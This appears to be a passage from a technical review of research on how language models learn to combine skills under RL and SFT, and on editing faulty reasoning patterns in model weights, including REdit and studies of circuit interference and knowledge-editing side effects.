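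Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on atomic tasks, and $c$ is a situation, meaning a skill together with its input. $q(c)$ is the share of atomic practice that consists of $c$, and $\mu_t(c)$ is the chance of meeting $c$ at step $t$ if the model has made no mistakes so far. The coverage factor $C_T$ is large when composed tasks often produce situations that were rare in atomic practice.

If atomic practice contains every situation in the same proportions as the composed tasks, $C_T$ equals $T$. With a 2% error rate, the model then fails at most 20% of 10-step tasks and 60% of 30-step tasks. If errors are independent, it fails 18% and 45%, respectively.

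Unfamiliar intermediate states can make failure much more common. Suppose that 5% of atomic practice problems start from a tree that has just had an entry deleted. The model gets 21% of those problems wrong and 1% of the others, so its overall atomic accuracy is still 98%. In a 10-step composed task that mixes insertions and deletions, half the steps might start from such a tree. The model then completes only $0.99^5 \times 0.79^5$, or 29%, of these tasks, instead of the 82% expected from 98% accuracy at every step. If each kind of tree counts as one situation, the coverage factor is 5/0.05 = 100. Multiplying it by the 2% atomic error rate gives a bound of 200%, which doesn't rule out any failure rate.

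Branching tasks also require the model to choose which branch to work on when two are ready at once. Atomic tasks never involve that choice, so the bound doesn't apply, and even perfect accuracy on them doesn't guarantee success on a branching task.

Errors don't accumulate when going from composed tasks to atomic ones. The first step of a composed task is itself an atomic task. If a mistake there always ruins the final answer, the model can't get the first step wrong more often than it fails the whole task. This partly explains why training on composed tasks also improves atomic skills, but the limit is loose, since a model that fails 45% of composed tasks could still get the first step wrong up to 45% of the time.

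These bounds show that transfer can fail, but not that it will. If accumulated errors were the only problem, atomic training would look worthwhile, since raising per-step accuracy from 98% to 99% would raise success on 30-step tasks from 55% to 74%. Where atomic training improved atomic accuracy but barely changed composed accuracy, there must have been another problem. The new skill may not have covered the states that arise partway through a task, or the model may have handled a step worse when it was part of a longer problem. The proof assumes that the second doesn't happen, which He and colleagues acknowledge makes it optimistic.

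### Learning to combine known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, separated learning skills from learning to combine them. They used SFT to teach 25 functions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one at a time. Each function transforms a string of letters, for example by removing its vowels or sorting its characters. The functions had meaningless names such as "func_16", so the model couldn't guess what they did. They then trained copies of the model on some of the functions and tested the copies on combinations of the others. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

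| Training after the initial SFT | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25 | about 0 |
| Repeated SFT on the model's own correct answers to pairs | 15 | at most 2.6 |
| RL on pairs | 64 | 27 |

RL on pairs also raised accuracy on four nested functions from 1% to 15%, although the model had never practised more than two.

Training on single functions transferred so badly that accumulated errors can't explain it. The model trained this way applied a single function correctly about 90% of the time, which would give 73% on three functions if combining them added no difficulty. More than half of its answers ignored the combination, for example by applying only one function, and most of the rest misread how the functions were nested. After RL on pairs, the model no longer ignored the combination, and its most common failure was a mistake within a single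 function.

The initial SFT may have contributed to the problem by teaching the model to expect only one function, since each of its roughly 116,000 examples used just one. If so, RL on pairs partly removed a habit that earlier training had created. The task also produces unfamiliar intermediate strings. The SFT problems started from strings of 3 to 10 characters, but one function puts brackets around every character and turns 10 characters into 50. The model then has to apply the next function to this much longer string.

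Some of what the model learned about combining functions carried over to Countdown, the arithmetic game described earlier. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown through SFT solved 17% of puzzles with three numbers. That rose to 35% after RL on string problems that included pairs of functions, compared with about 20% after RL on single functions. The string training didn't help without the SFT on Countdown, and even the best model solved only about 6% of puzzles with four numbers. On harder string problems, the advantage of RL grew as the models got more attempts, which makes these results some of the better evidence in the dispute over whether RL adds new abilities.

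### When a few composed examples are enough

Atomic training can also prepare a model very well for composed training. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied how Qwen2.5-1.5B answers questions that combine a memorised fact with one in the text provided. For example, a passage might name a magazine's new editor, while the model has to recall who the editor's business partner is and what that person does. The researchers invented the people and facts, so they couldn't have been in the model's pretraining data.

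One kind of atomic practice used only memorised facts, and the other used only facts from a passage. The table gives percentage accuracy after SFT alone on questions that mix both kinds of fact. A relation is a link such as "business partner of".

| SFT data | Sequences of relations seen in training | New sequences of familiar relations | Sequences with an unfamiliar relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both atomic skills | 35.2 | 28.2 | 24.1 |
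| Composed questions | 90.3 | 76.3 | 18.4 |

Atomic SFT alone was not enough, but adding RL on 12,800 composed questions nearly doubled accuracy in all three columns. A model that had learned only one of the atomic skills didn't generalise well after the same RL. Neither did models that had started with SFT on a small number of composed questions, even though their scores before RL were similar. A model's score before RL was therefore a poor predictor of how much it would gain.

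After both kinds of atomic SFT, training on as few as 50 composed questions clearly improved results, whether by RL, full SFT or LoRA. Training on 12,800 questions gave roughly the same average over the three columns as SFT on the full set of about 181,000. On unfamiliar relations, RL did much better than further SFT, while SFT did best on sequences in its training data.

The kind of error also changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after RL, its first mistake before RL involved a fact from the passage 86% of the time, usually early in the reasoning. After RL, its first mistake involved a memorised fact 70% of the time, usually near the end. The model had apparently learned to connect the two sources, leaving recall as the main obstacle.

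However, these skills are not fully atomic, because each practice question already linked two to five facts, all from memory or all from a passage. The model had therefore practised carrying results from one step to the next, and mainly had to learn to switch between the two sources. Similarly, Abdulsalam and colleagues found that RL reliably produced shortcuts only if pretraining had often shown several steps in a row.

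### Necessary but not sufficient

The studies' seemingly conflicting results on the value of atomic training are consistent if atomic skills are necessary for a composed task but not sufficient. He and colleagues tested atomic RL without any composed practice, whereas in all the successes that Cheng and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues report, the model practiced composed tasks after learning the atomic skills.

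*Necessary* means that the model needs the skills by the time it solves the task, though it may acquire or improve some of them during composed training. For example, the models in the data-structure experiments could already insert and delete to some extent, and composed RL made them better at it. Yuan and colleagues say they haven't shown that separate atomic training is strictly necessary, but they argue that it is more efficient than hoping RL will discover complex skills from scratch.

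Evidence from mathematics also suggests that learning skills separately isn't enough to combine them on harder problems. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL on isolated mathematical skills often brought accuracy on those skills above 69%, but seldom helped with problems that needed two of them. Yuan and colleagues suggest this was because the training never rewarded combining skills.

It is less clear how much practice a model needs on combined problems before RL. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL on problems with three to five parts worked well if the preceding SFT had included some two-part problems. Without those, RL brought no improvement, although the model had all the separate skills. The paper sees a tension between this result and the string experiments, where SFT had covered only single functions. The difficulty of the first RL problems may explain the difference. The string model started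 RL on pairs of functions, some of which it could already solve. A model that starts on problems with three or more parts may never solve one, leaving GRPO with no correct answers to reward.

A developer who has repaired one skill would therefore do well to add short problems that combine it with other skills, either as worked examples or as RL problems that the model can sometimes solve. Training on that skill alone could leave the model unable to use it in harder tasks.

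### Testing whether the parts are in place

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, designed a test to tell whether a model that fails a task requiring multiple skills lacks a skill or can't combine the ones it has. For example, to say whether the telephone or powered flight came first, a model needs two dates, 1876 and 1903. The researchers first checked that the model gave each fact consistently when they reworded the question, then that it could answer each part of the problem separately. They counted a wrong answer to the whole question as a failure to combine only if the model passed both checks.

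Three models were about equally good at recalling single facts but very different at comparing two of them:

| Model | How the study classifies its training | Stable recall of facts | Failures with two facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | RL on checkable answers | 87.7% | 0 of 17 (0%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLHF | 89.9% | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| DeepHermes-3 | SFT on written reasoning | 88.0% | 9 of 19 (47%) |

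The 47-point gap between the first and last models doesn't show that RL is better than SFT at teaching models to combine facts. The two have different base models and differ in much of their training data, and fewer than 20 questions passed both checks for each model.

A second experiment is more informative because it trains LoRA versions of a single model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same questions, which involved two or four facts. The table gives the percentage of failures among questions that passed both checks.

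| Training | Two facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 69.8 |
| SFT on answers | 19.0 | 63.8 |
| SFT on reasoning and answers | 23.5 | 76.9 |
| GRPO | 4.2 | 24.5 |

Recall of single facts stayed between 85% and 89% in all four versions, so GRPO must have improved how the model used its facts. SFT on written reasoning seems to have made this slightly worse. The same approach with GRPO also worked on a Llama model.

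The improvement shrank as questions required more facts. After GRPO on two- and four-fact questions, the failure rate fell from 78.9% to 59.5% on six-fact questions, but only from 81.1% to 74.2% on eight-fact questions. A more heavily trained version, which had also been trained on six-fact questions, still failed 71.9% of the eight-fact questions. Adding eight-fact questions to its training reduced this to 36.0%, so the model could learn to handle longer combinations but had to be trained on them.

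Many of the test's apparent failures to combine skills may come from the answer format, because the instructions allowed only one to four short sentences of reasoning. When Qwen3-8B could reason at length, it solved 23 of the 32 longer questions that it had failed after passing the checks. Of 251 failures examined across the models, 70 had substantially correct reasoning but a problem with format or scoring. GRPO may have partly taught the model to work within the tight limit. If these problems were fixed, the method could still show whether a model that has learned a rule fails to apply it in a longer argument.

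### When training bundles the steps

Training on composed tasks does not always teach their parts, although the asymmetry that He and colleagues found might suggest that it does. *Zipping the Thought* (Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception in small Qwen and Llama models trained on long arithmetic problems, where every written step carried out two operations at once. If a problem starts with 4, multiplies by 3, subtracts 1 and multiplies by 2, the first step would be 4 × 3 − 1 = 11, which leaves one operation. The models had never practised a step with only one operation, because all their training problems had an even number of operations.

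After SFT, the models could solve longer problems with an even number of operations, but on those with an odd number they did little better than guessing. The answers were whole numbers from 0 to 22, so a random guess is right about 4% of the time. The models are capable of a single operation such as multiplying 11 by 2, but SFT had apparently tied them so closely to the two-operation format that they couldn't do a single operation when a problem required one.

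RL on problems with an odd number of operations, from 9 to 15, corrected this without any examples of single steps. The models also did much better on problems with an odd number of operations from 25 to 103. Their answers got longer when the reward first rose, then shorter. The researchers think the models first wrote out every operation separately, then went back to pairs for most of the problem and used a single step for the remaining operation.

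Training on combined tasks therefore seems to improve individual skills most when the model can work through the steps itself, as in the data-structure experiments. SFT on bundled steps can keep a model from recognizing the individual steps, even if it could probably carry them out before. The arithmetic problems used only three operations in a simple chain, so they don't show whether RL would separate bundled steps as easily in a medical argument or a proof, where the reasoning can be divided in many more ways.

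## Can one faulty reasoning pattern be edited in the weights?

The methods described so far change what a model practises and let training determine which weights change. If researchers knew which weights produce one faulty inference, they might correct it with a few small updates. Methods for editing single facts, such as who holds an office, already work roughly like this. Lei and colleagues extend the idea to rules of inference in *Reforming the Mechanism* (ICLR 2026) and call it "reasoning editing".

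### One pattern in many subjects

Lei and colleagues chose propositional logic because it makes clear which problems share a pattern. A pattern is a template with premises, a goal and placeholders for the content. The model must say whether the premises make the goal true, make it false, or leave it undetermined ("N/A").

For modus tollens, the premises are "if A then B" and "not B", and the goal is "A". In a medical version, the premises might be that patients with measles have a rash and that this patient has no rash, and the question would be whether the patient has measles. In a legal version, the premises might be that a tenant whose lease has expired has received a notice and that this tenant has received none, and the question would be whether the lease has expired. Both answers are "false", because the answer depends only on the template. In the aneurysm example, the premises are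 "if A then B or C" and "not B", so the right answer is "N/A", but a model with the fault answers "false".

The questions came from ContextHub, a benchmark that fills each template with content from 11 subject areas and with meaningless strings of letters. Each template has five versions in each of these 12 domains, for a total of 60 questions. The benchmark has 360, 600 and 2,880 questions at the three difficulty levels in the study, which implies only 6, 10 and 48 templates.

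### Generality against locality

For each edit, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 10 steps on a single question and its correct label. An edit succeeds if the model then answers that question correctly. Its generality is the model's accuracy on other questions from the same template, so 40 correct answers on the other 59 questions would give a generality of 68%. Its locality is the share of the model's correct answers to questions from other templates that stay correct after the edit. If 188 of 200 stay correct, locality is 94%.

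The paper's formula for locality leaves out the condition that the answers were correct before the edit. The reported scores of around 94% presumably include that condition, since the unedited model gets only 45% to 61% of questions right.

When Lei and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0002, generality rose and locality fell. A rough calculation shows why. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the edited question, $g'$ the gradient on some other question, and $\eta$ the learning rate. One small step of plain gradient descent changes the loss on the other question by about

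$$-\eta\; g \cdot g'$$

A higher learning rate therefore increases both the wanted and unwanted effects. Improving both generality and locality would require questions that share a pattern to have gradients pointing in similar directions, and questions that don't to have gradients nearly at right angles. Lei and colleagues aim for something similar by changing the model's circuits before editing it.

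### Estimating a circuit

A circuit is the set of connections inside a network that carries out a given behaviour. To estimate one, Lei and colleagues ran the model on a question and on an altered version, which kept the premises but asked about the first variable in them instead of the goal. They then scored each connection $e$ by

$$\nabla_{v_e} s \cdot \big(v_e^{\text{altered}} - v_e^{\text{original}}\big)$$

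where $v_e$ is the connection's activation and $s$ is the log-probability of the correct label. If $s$ rises by 2 for each unit of activation and the altered question lowers the activation by 0.3, the predicted change is −0.6, so the connection supports the right answer. This method, edge attribution patching, approximates what would happen if researchers replaced each activation in turn, which would take far longer. They averaged the scores over 10 questions per pattern and kept the top 5% of connections.

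They compared circuits using three measures of distance. If $w_i(e)$ is the weight of connection $e$ in circuit $i$, the weighted Jaccard distance is

$$d(i,j) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \min\{w_i(e), w_j(e)\}}{\sum_e \max\{w_i(e), w_j(e)\}}$$

Suppose one circuit has connections a (0.5) and b (0.3), and another has a (0.4) and c (0.6). The minimums add up to 0.4 and the maximums to 1.4, so the distance, which is one minus their ratio, is 0.71. The "edit distance" divides the sum of the absolute differences, here 1.0, by the same 1.4, and also gives 0.71. The two measures always agree, apart from a tiny constant, because the absolute difference between two numbers is the larger minus the smaller. The study therefore has two separate measures rather than three. Optimal transport, the other measure, also accounts for how far apart the connections are in the network.

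### The "Circuit-Interference Law"

The researchers then edited one pattern at a time and recorded how much accuracy changed, up or down, on each of the others. Patterns with more similar circuits interfered with each other more. The correlation between circuit distance and interference was negative for every distance measure, and remained so across random seeds, data subsets and edit sizes.

Lei and colleagues call this the "Circuit-Interference Law" and describe interference as directly proportional to the overlap between circuits. A negative correlation doesn't show that twice the overlap brings twice the interference. The correlation could also have another cause. The circuit scores are based on the probability of the correct label, so two patterns with the answer "false" may have similar circuits partly because they share that answer. An edit that makes the model more likely to answer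 "false" would then affect both.

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support for the idea in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They studied sentiment classification, question answering and translation in four models with up to 7 billion parameters, and found that fine-tuning on one task could harm another when the two shared many important components. However, the layers with the most important components were not the ones that fine-tuning changed most, so a circuit may be a poor predictor of where training will change the model.

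Circuits that share few neurons aren't necessarily independent either. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) examined tasks with a circular order, such as months, weekdays and musical notes. In a Qwen model, the circuits for different tasks typically shared only about 12% of their neurons, yet activations from one task could help repair another.

It is also unclear how well current methods identify circuits. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks in models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. With a method closely related to the one Lei and colleagues used, disabling a task's own circuit of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than disabling another task's. The circuits that two estimation methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while those that one of the methods found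 for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to a task, but few of their neurons recurred from one example to the next.

Even different versions of the same task can produce different circuits. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the average overlap between the circuits for different versions ranged from 0.30 to 0.66. In one case, a version's own circuit reproduced 93% of the model's behaviour on that version, while another version's circuit reproduced only 39%. An estimated circuit can still help predict interference even if it isn't the true mechanism, but these results make it risky to assume that it shows where one rule is stored.

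### Reshaping the circuits before the edit

REdit, the method that Lei and colleagues propose, first trains the model so that questions with the same pattern have more similar circuits and questions with different patterns have less similar ones. Each pattern's connection scores form a vector $\tilde w$, scaled to length 1. For a group of questions $i$, another group $i^+$ with the same pattern, and groups $j$ with other patterns, the loss is

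$$-\log \frac{e^{\tilde w_i \cdot \tilde w_{i^+}}}{e^{\tilde w_i \cdot \tilde w_{i^+}} + \sum_j e^{\tilde w_i \cdot \tilde w_j}}$$

With a similarity of 0.8 to the matching group and 0.6 to a single non-matching one, the contrastive loss is 0.60. If training changes these similarities to 0.9 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.40. The loss uses the scores of all connections, rather than a list of the top 5%, because such a list changes abruptly and gradient descent can't optimize through abrupt changes.

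Training only on these comparisons might separate the patterns in the data without helping with new ones. REdit therefore uses a form of meta-learning. In each round, it starts from the current weights, takes five training steps on each of two sampled comparisons, and moves the weights towards the average of the two results. This favours changes that help with both.

Two protections limit the damage to existing abilities. One penalises changes in the model's predictions on questions it already answers correctly. The other weakens the part of an update $u$ that would affect the model's answers to the questions in the current comparison. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss on those answers, the update becomes

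$$u' = u - \rho\,\frac{u \cdot g}{g \cdot g}\,g$$

Lei and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.5, which removes half of the component of the update $u$ that lies along $g$. For $u = (3, 1)$ and $g = (1, 0)$, the new update is (1.5, 1).

Unlike this description, the paper's pseudocode uses the update itself as $g$, which would only halve the size of every step. The stated settings would also move the weights just a millionth of the way towards the average in each round, so the actual program presumably works differently. Anyone repeating the study would need to check the code.

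Reshaping took a little over three hours on four A100 processors, in 200 rounds of about a minute each. After that, each edit was an ordinary LoRA update on one question.

### How well the edits worked

The researchers compared REdit with LoRA alone and with two fact-editing methods, ROME and AlphaEdit. ROME changes how a middle layer responds to a particular input so that the model produces the new fact. AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that should not affect other stored knowledge. The table gives the scores in percent.

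| Method | Generality, level 1 | Locality, level 1 | Generality, level 2 | Locality, level 2 | Generality, level 3 | Locality, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 60.7 | – | 53.2 | – | 45.1 | – |
| LoRA | 63.8 | 84.9 | 58.4 | 91.5 | 50.1 | 92.3 |
| ROME | 67.8 | 89.8 | 61.3 | 93.1 | 51.5 | 94.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 67.9 | 87.0 | 58.8 | 93.3 | 54.2 | 92.2 |
| REdit | 74.1 | 94.3 | 64.8 | 94.3 | 55.0 | 94.4 |

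REdit did best on five of the six measures and clearly beat LoRA, but its average lead over the best rivals was only about 2%. On the hardest questions, its generality was 0.8 points higher than AlphaEdit's, which is less than the spread of 1.6 that the paper reports for REdit's own score. ROME often failed even on the edited question, perhaps because changes to a middle layer are too narrow for reasoning that depends on many parts of the network. A fourth rival, BIMT, which trains a network to be more modular, reached a generality of 72.2% at the easiest level but a locality of only 61.5%.

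REdit left most of the errors in place. At the easiest level, it reduced the error rate on the edited pattern from 39.3% to 25.9%, removing about a third of the errors. At the other two levels, it removed about 25% and 18%. The edited model would still often make the same mistake in a question with different content.

Removing any one of the meta-learning or protection steps lowered generality at the easiest level by at most 1.2 points, but lowered locality by 3.6 to 4.8 points. The protections mattered more for generality on the hardest questions, where it fell to 50.9% without the gradient protection and 51.8% without the prediction penalty.

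Lei and colleagues also reshaped the model on only 20–80% of the patterns and then edited the others. Scores fell slightly as the share shrank but stayed higher than without reshaping. This is encouraging because developers can't list every pattern in advance.

REdit also raised generality in Gemma-3-1B, a smaller model, from 47.1% to 70.8% at the easiest level, compared with 64.8% for LoRA. On questions about dates, generality for the original Qwen model rose from 41.5% to 57.6%, and locality was 90.7%.

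All the methods did worse in mathematics than in logic, but REdit again did best. The test used 600 problems from TemplateGSM, a set of word problems with interchangeable names and numbers. In one template, a person sells some items in April and more in May, and the model must find the total. Two different stories count as different patterns even if they need the same addition, so the test measures whether an edit carries over to other versions of the same story more than whether it repairs a kind of inference.

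### What could explain the gains

Reshaping alone slightly improved accuracy at all three levels, with the largest gain at the easiest. Some of REdit's lead in generality therefore comes from this earlier training. The training also used the correct labels of many ContextHub questions, while LoRA, ROME and AlphaEdit used only the question being edited. A useful control would give the model the same amount of training on the same questions, with the same protections but without the contrastive loss. If LoRA edits then worked as well as REdit, changing the circuits would not be the reason for REdit's lead.

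The shared labels also allow a shortcut. Every question from a modus tollens template has the answer "false", so an edit could raise generality just by making the model answer "false" more often. Locality only partly penalises this, because correct "false" answers to other patterns would stay correct. Locality also averages over all the other patterns, so it could hide damage to the few that most resemble the edited one. For example, a model repaired on modus tollens should still answer "N/A" when the premises are "if A then B" and "not A" and the question is whether B is true.

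Methods for editing facts seem to take shortcuts that make a model give the new answer even where it is wrong. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine methods, including AlphaEdit. In one example, a model edited to say that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". On one dataset, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the new answer to 95.6% of ordinary prompts after AlphaEdit and to 73.1% of the negated ones. Language models may handle negation badly without any editing, so the edits may not have caused every failure. But in a separate test, an edited Qwen model that could state 86.0% of the new facts judged only 31.2% of them correctly when asked whether they were true or false. Tests of reasoning edits also need questions that resemble the edited ones but have different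 answers.

### Larger models and written reasoning

There appears to be no independent replication of REdit, and no test of it on a model with more than 3 billion parameters. In the REdit tests, the model was told to answer logic questions with only "True", "False" or "N/A". A model that writes out its reasoning could apply a rule correctly in its first answer and then misapply it in the middle of an argument. Edits to facts can fail in this way. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* that edited models often recall a new fact but don't use it in multi-step reasoning.

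The closest test with larger models and written reasoning is *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, in which Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) worked with Apple to improve the mathematical performance of models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem to find the single token that decided the outcome. In one solution, after "6 girls were absent, but", the word "the" led to the right answer and "no" to the wrong one. They searched for the attention heads and neurons that favoured the better token and trained only those.

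The table shows percent accuracy on GSM-Symbolic, the word problems with changing names and numbers described earlier. The third column shows accuracy after the same training on the same tokens, with no limit on which components could change.

| Model | Before | Training the circuit only | Training any component | LoRA on full solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1 | 52.5 | 53.2 | 57.9 |
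| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7 | 88.1 | 87.5 | 85.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 74.6 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 79.7 |

The method produced gains, and in the 9-billion-parameter model, changing as little as 0.17% of the components was enough. But limiting the training to a circuit brought no consistent benefit, even for preserving other abilities, since scores on tests of general knowledge and truthfulness barely fell with or without the limit. Choosing the right token apparently mattered more than choosing the right components. The results don't show whether an edit can fix one kind of inference, because the method targeted mathematical errors in general and the test problems used the same templates as the training problems.

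A model with several faults would need several edits, which together can damage its other abilities. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) edited facts in a text-only reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. After 10 edits with ROME, its accuracy in mathematics had fallen by an average of 2.7 points, and after 100 it was almost zero. This collapse isn't inevitable, since the model kept nearly all of its mathematical ability through 100 edits with AlphaEdit.

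Ren and colleagues hypothesize that small edits do damage because some directions in a model's activations normally vary very little. Shifting activations by 0.01 hardly matters along a direction where they typically vary by 10, but where they typically vary by 0.001, the same shift is ten times the normal variation. Later layers then receive inputs unlike any from training. Larger distortions did go with worse results for several editing methods, though not for AlphaEdit. Lei and colleagues evaluated each edit separately, so their results don't show what happens when a developer repairs several patterns in the same model.

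### When an edit breaks the reasoning itself

Edits can also stop a model from reasoning before it answers. In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited facts in Vision-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes images and text and writes its reasoning and answer between separate markers. The table shows how often the model still used this format after a single edit, and how often its output was repetitive or garbled.

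| Method | Valid format | Broken output |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| LoRA | 0.0% | 18.5% |
| WISE (trains a substitute set of weights) | 0.0% | 68.0% |
| GRACE (looks up stored edits inside the network) | 0.5% | 7.5% |
| LiveEdit (adds small trained modules) | 53.9% | 1.5% |
| IKE (puts the new fact in the prompt) | 85.5% | 0.0% |

A model that fails the format may still be reasoning. After LoRA edits, most of the model's output was readable, and a language model judge often found that it had used the new fact correctly. But the result is still a serious warning for REdit, whose last step is also a LoRA update on a short answer. Training on answers alone may teach a model to skip its reasoning, as Mendi and Bent found when they trained a model only on its final decision.

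The usual test of an edit can miss cases where the model rejects the new fact while reasoning. It feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and checks whether the model would have predicted each next token, so the model never has to write any reasoning. The editing methods scored close to 100% on this test, but when Vision-R1 wrote freely, it sometimes rejected the new fact. One edit was meant to make it identify a picture of a university library in Mexico as Brasenose College, Oxford. In its reasoning, the model correctly identified the library and dismissed the edit, which counts as a failed edit even though the visual reasoning was good.

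Huang and colleagues' method, CRANE, stores new facts outside the model instead of changing the weights for each edit. It retrieves the relevant fact and adds it to the prompt. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B once, with SFT and then GRPO, to use such facts when they apply and ignore them when they don't. The trained model kept the required format in 99.9% of answers and used the new fact correctly in 96.9% of cases where the image contradicted it. However, when the retrieved fact was unrelated to the image, it still influenced the model's reasoning or answer about a third of the time.

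A similar system could store corrected rules of inference, but a rule would be harder to retrieve than a fact. A fact about Brasenose College can be found by matching the question's subject, whereas the measles and lease questions rely on the same rule but have almost no words in common.
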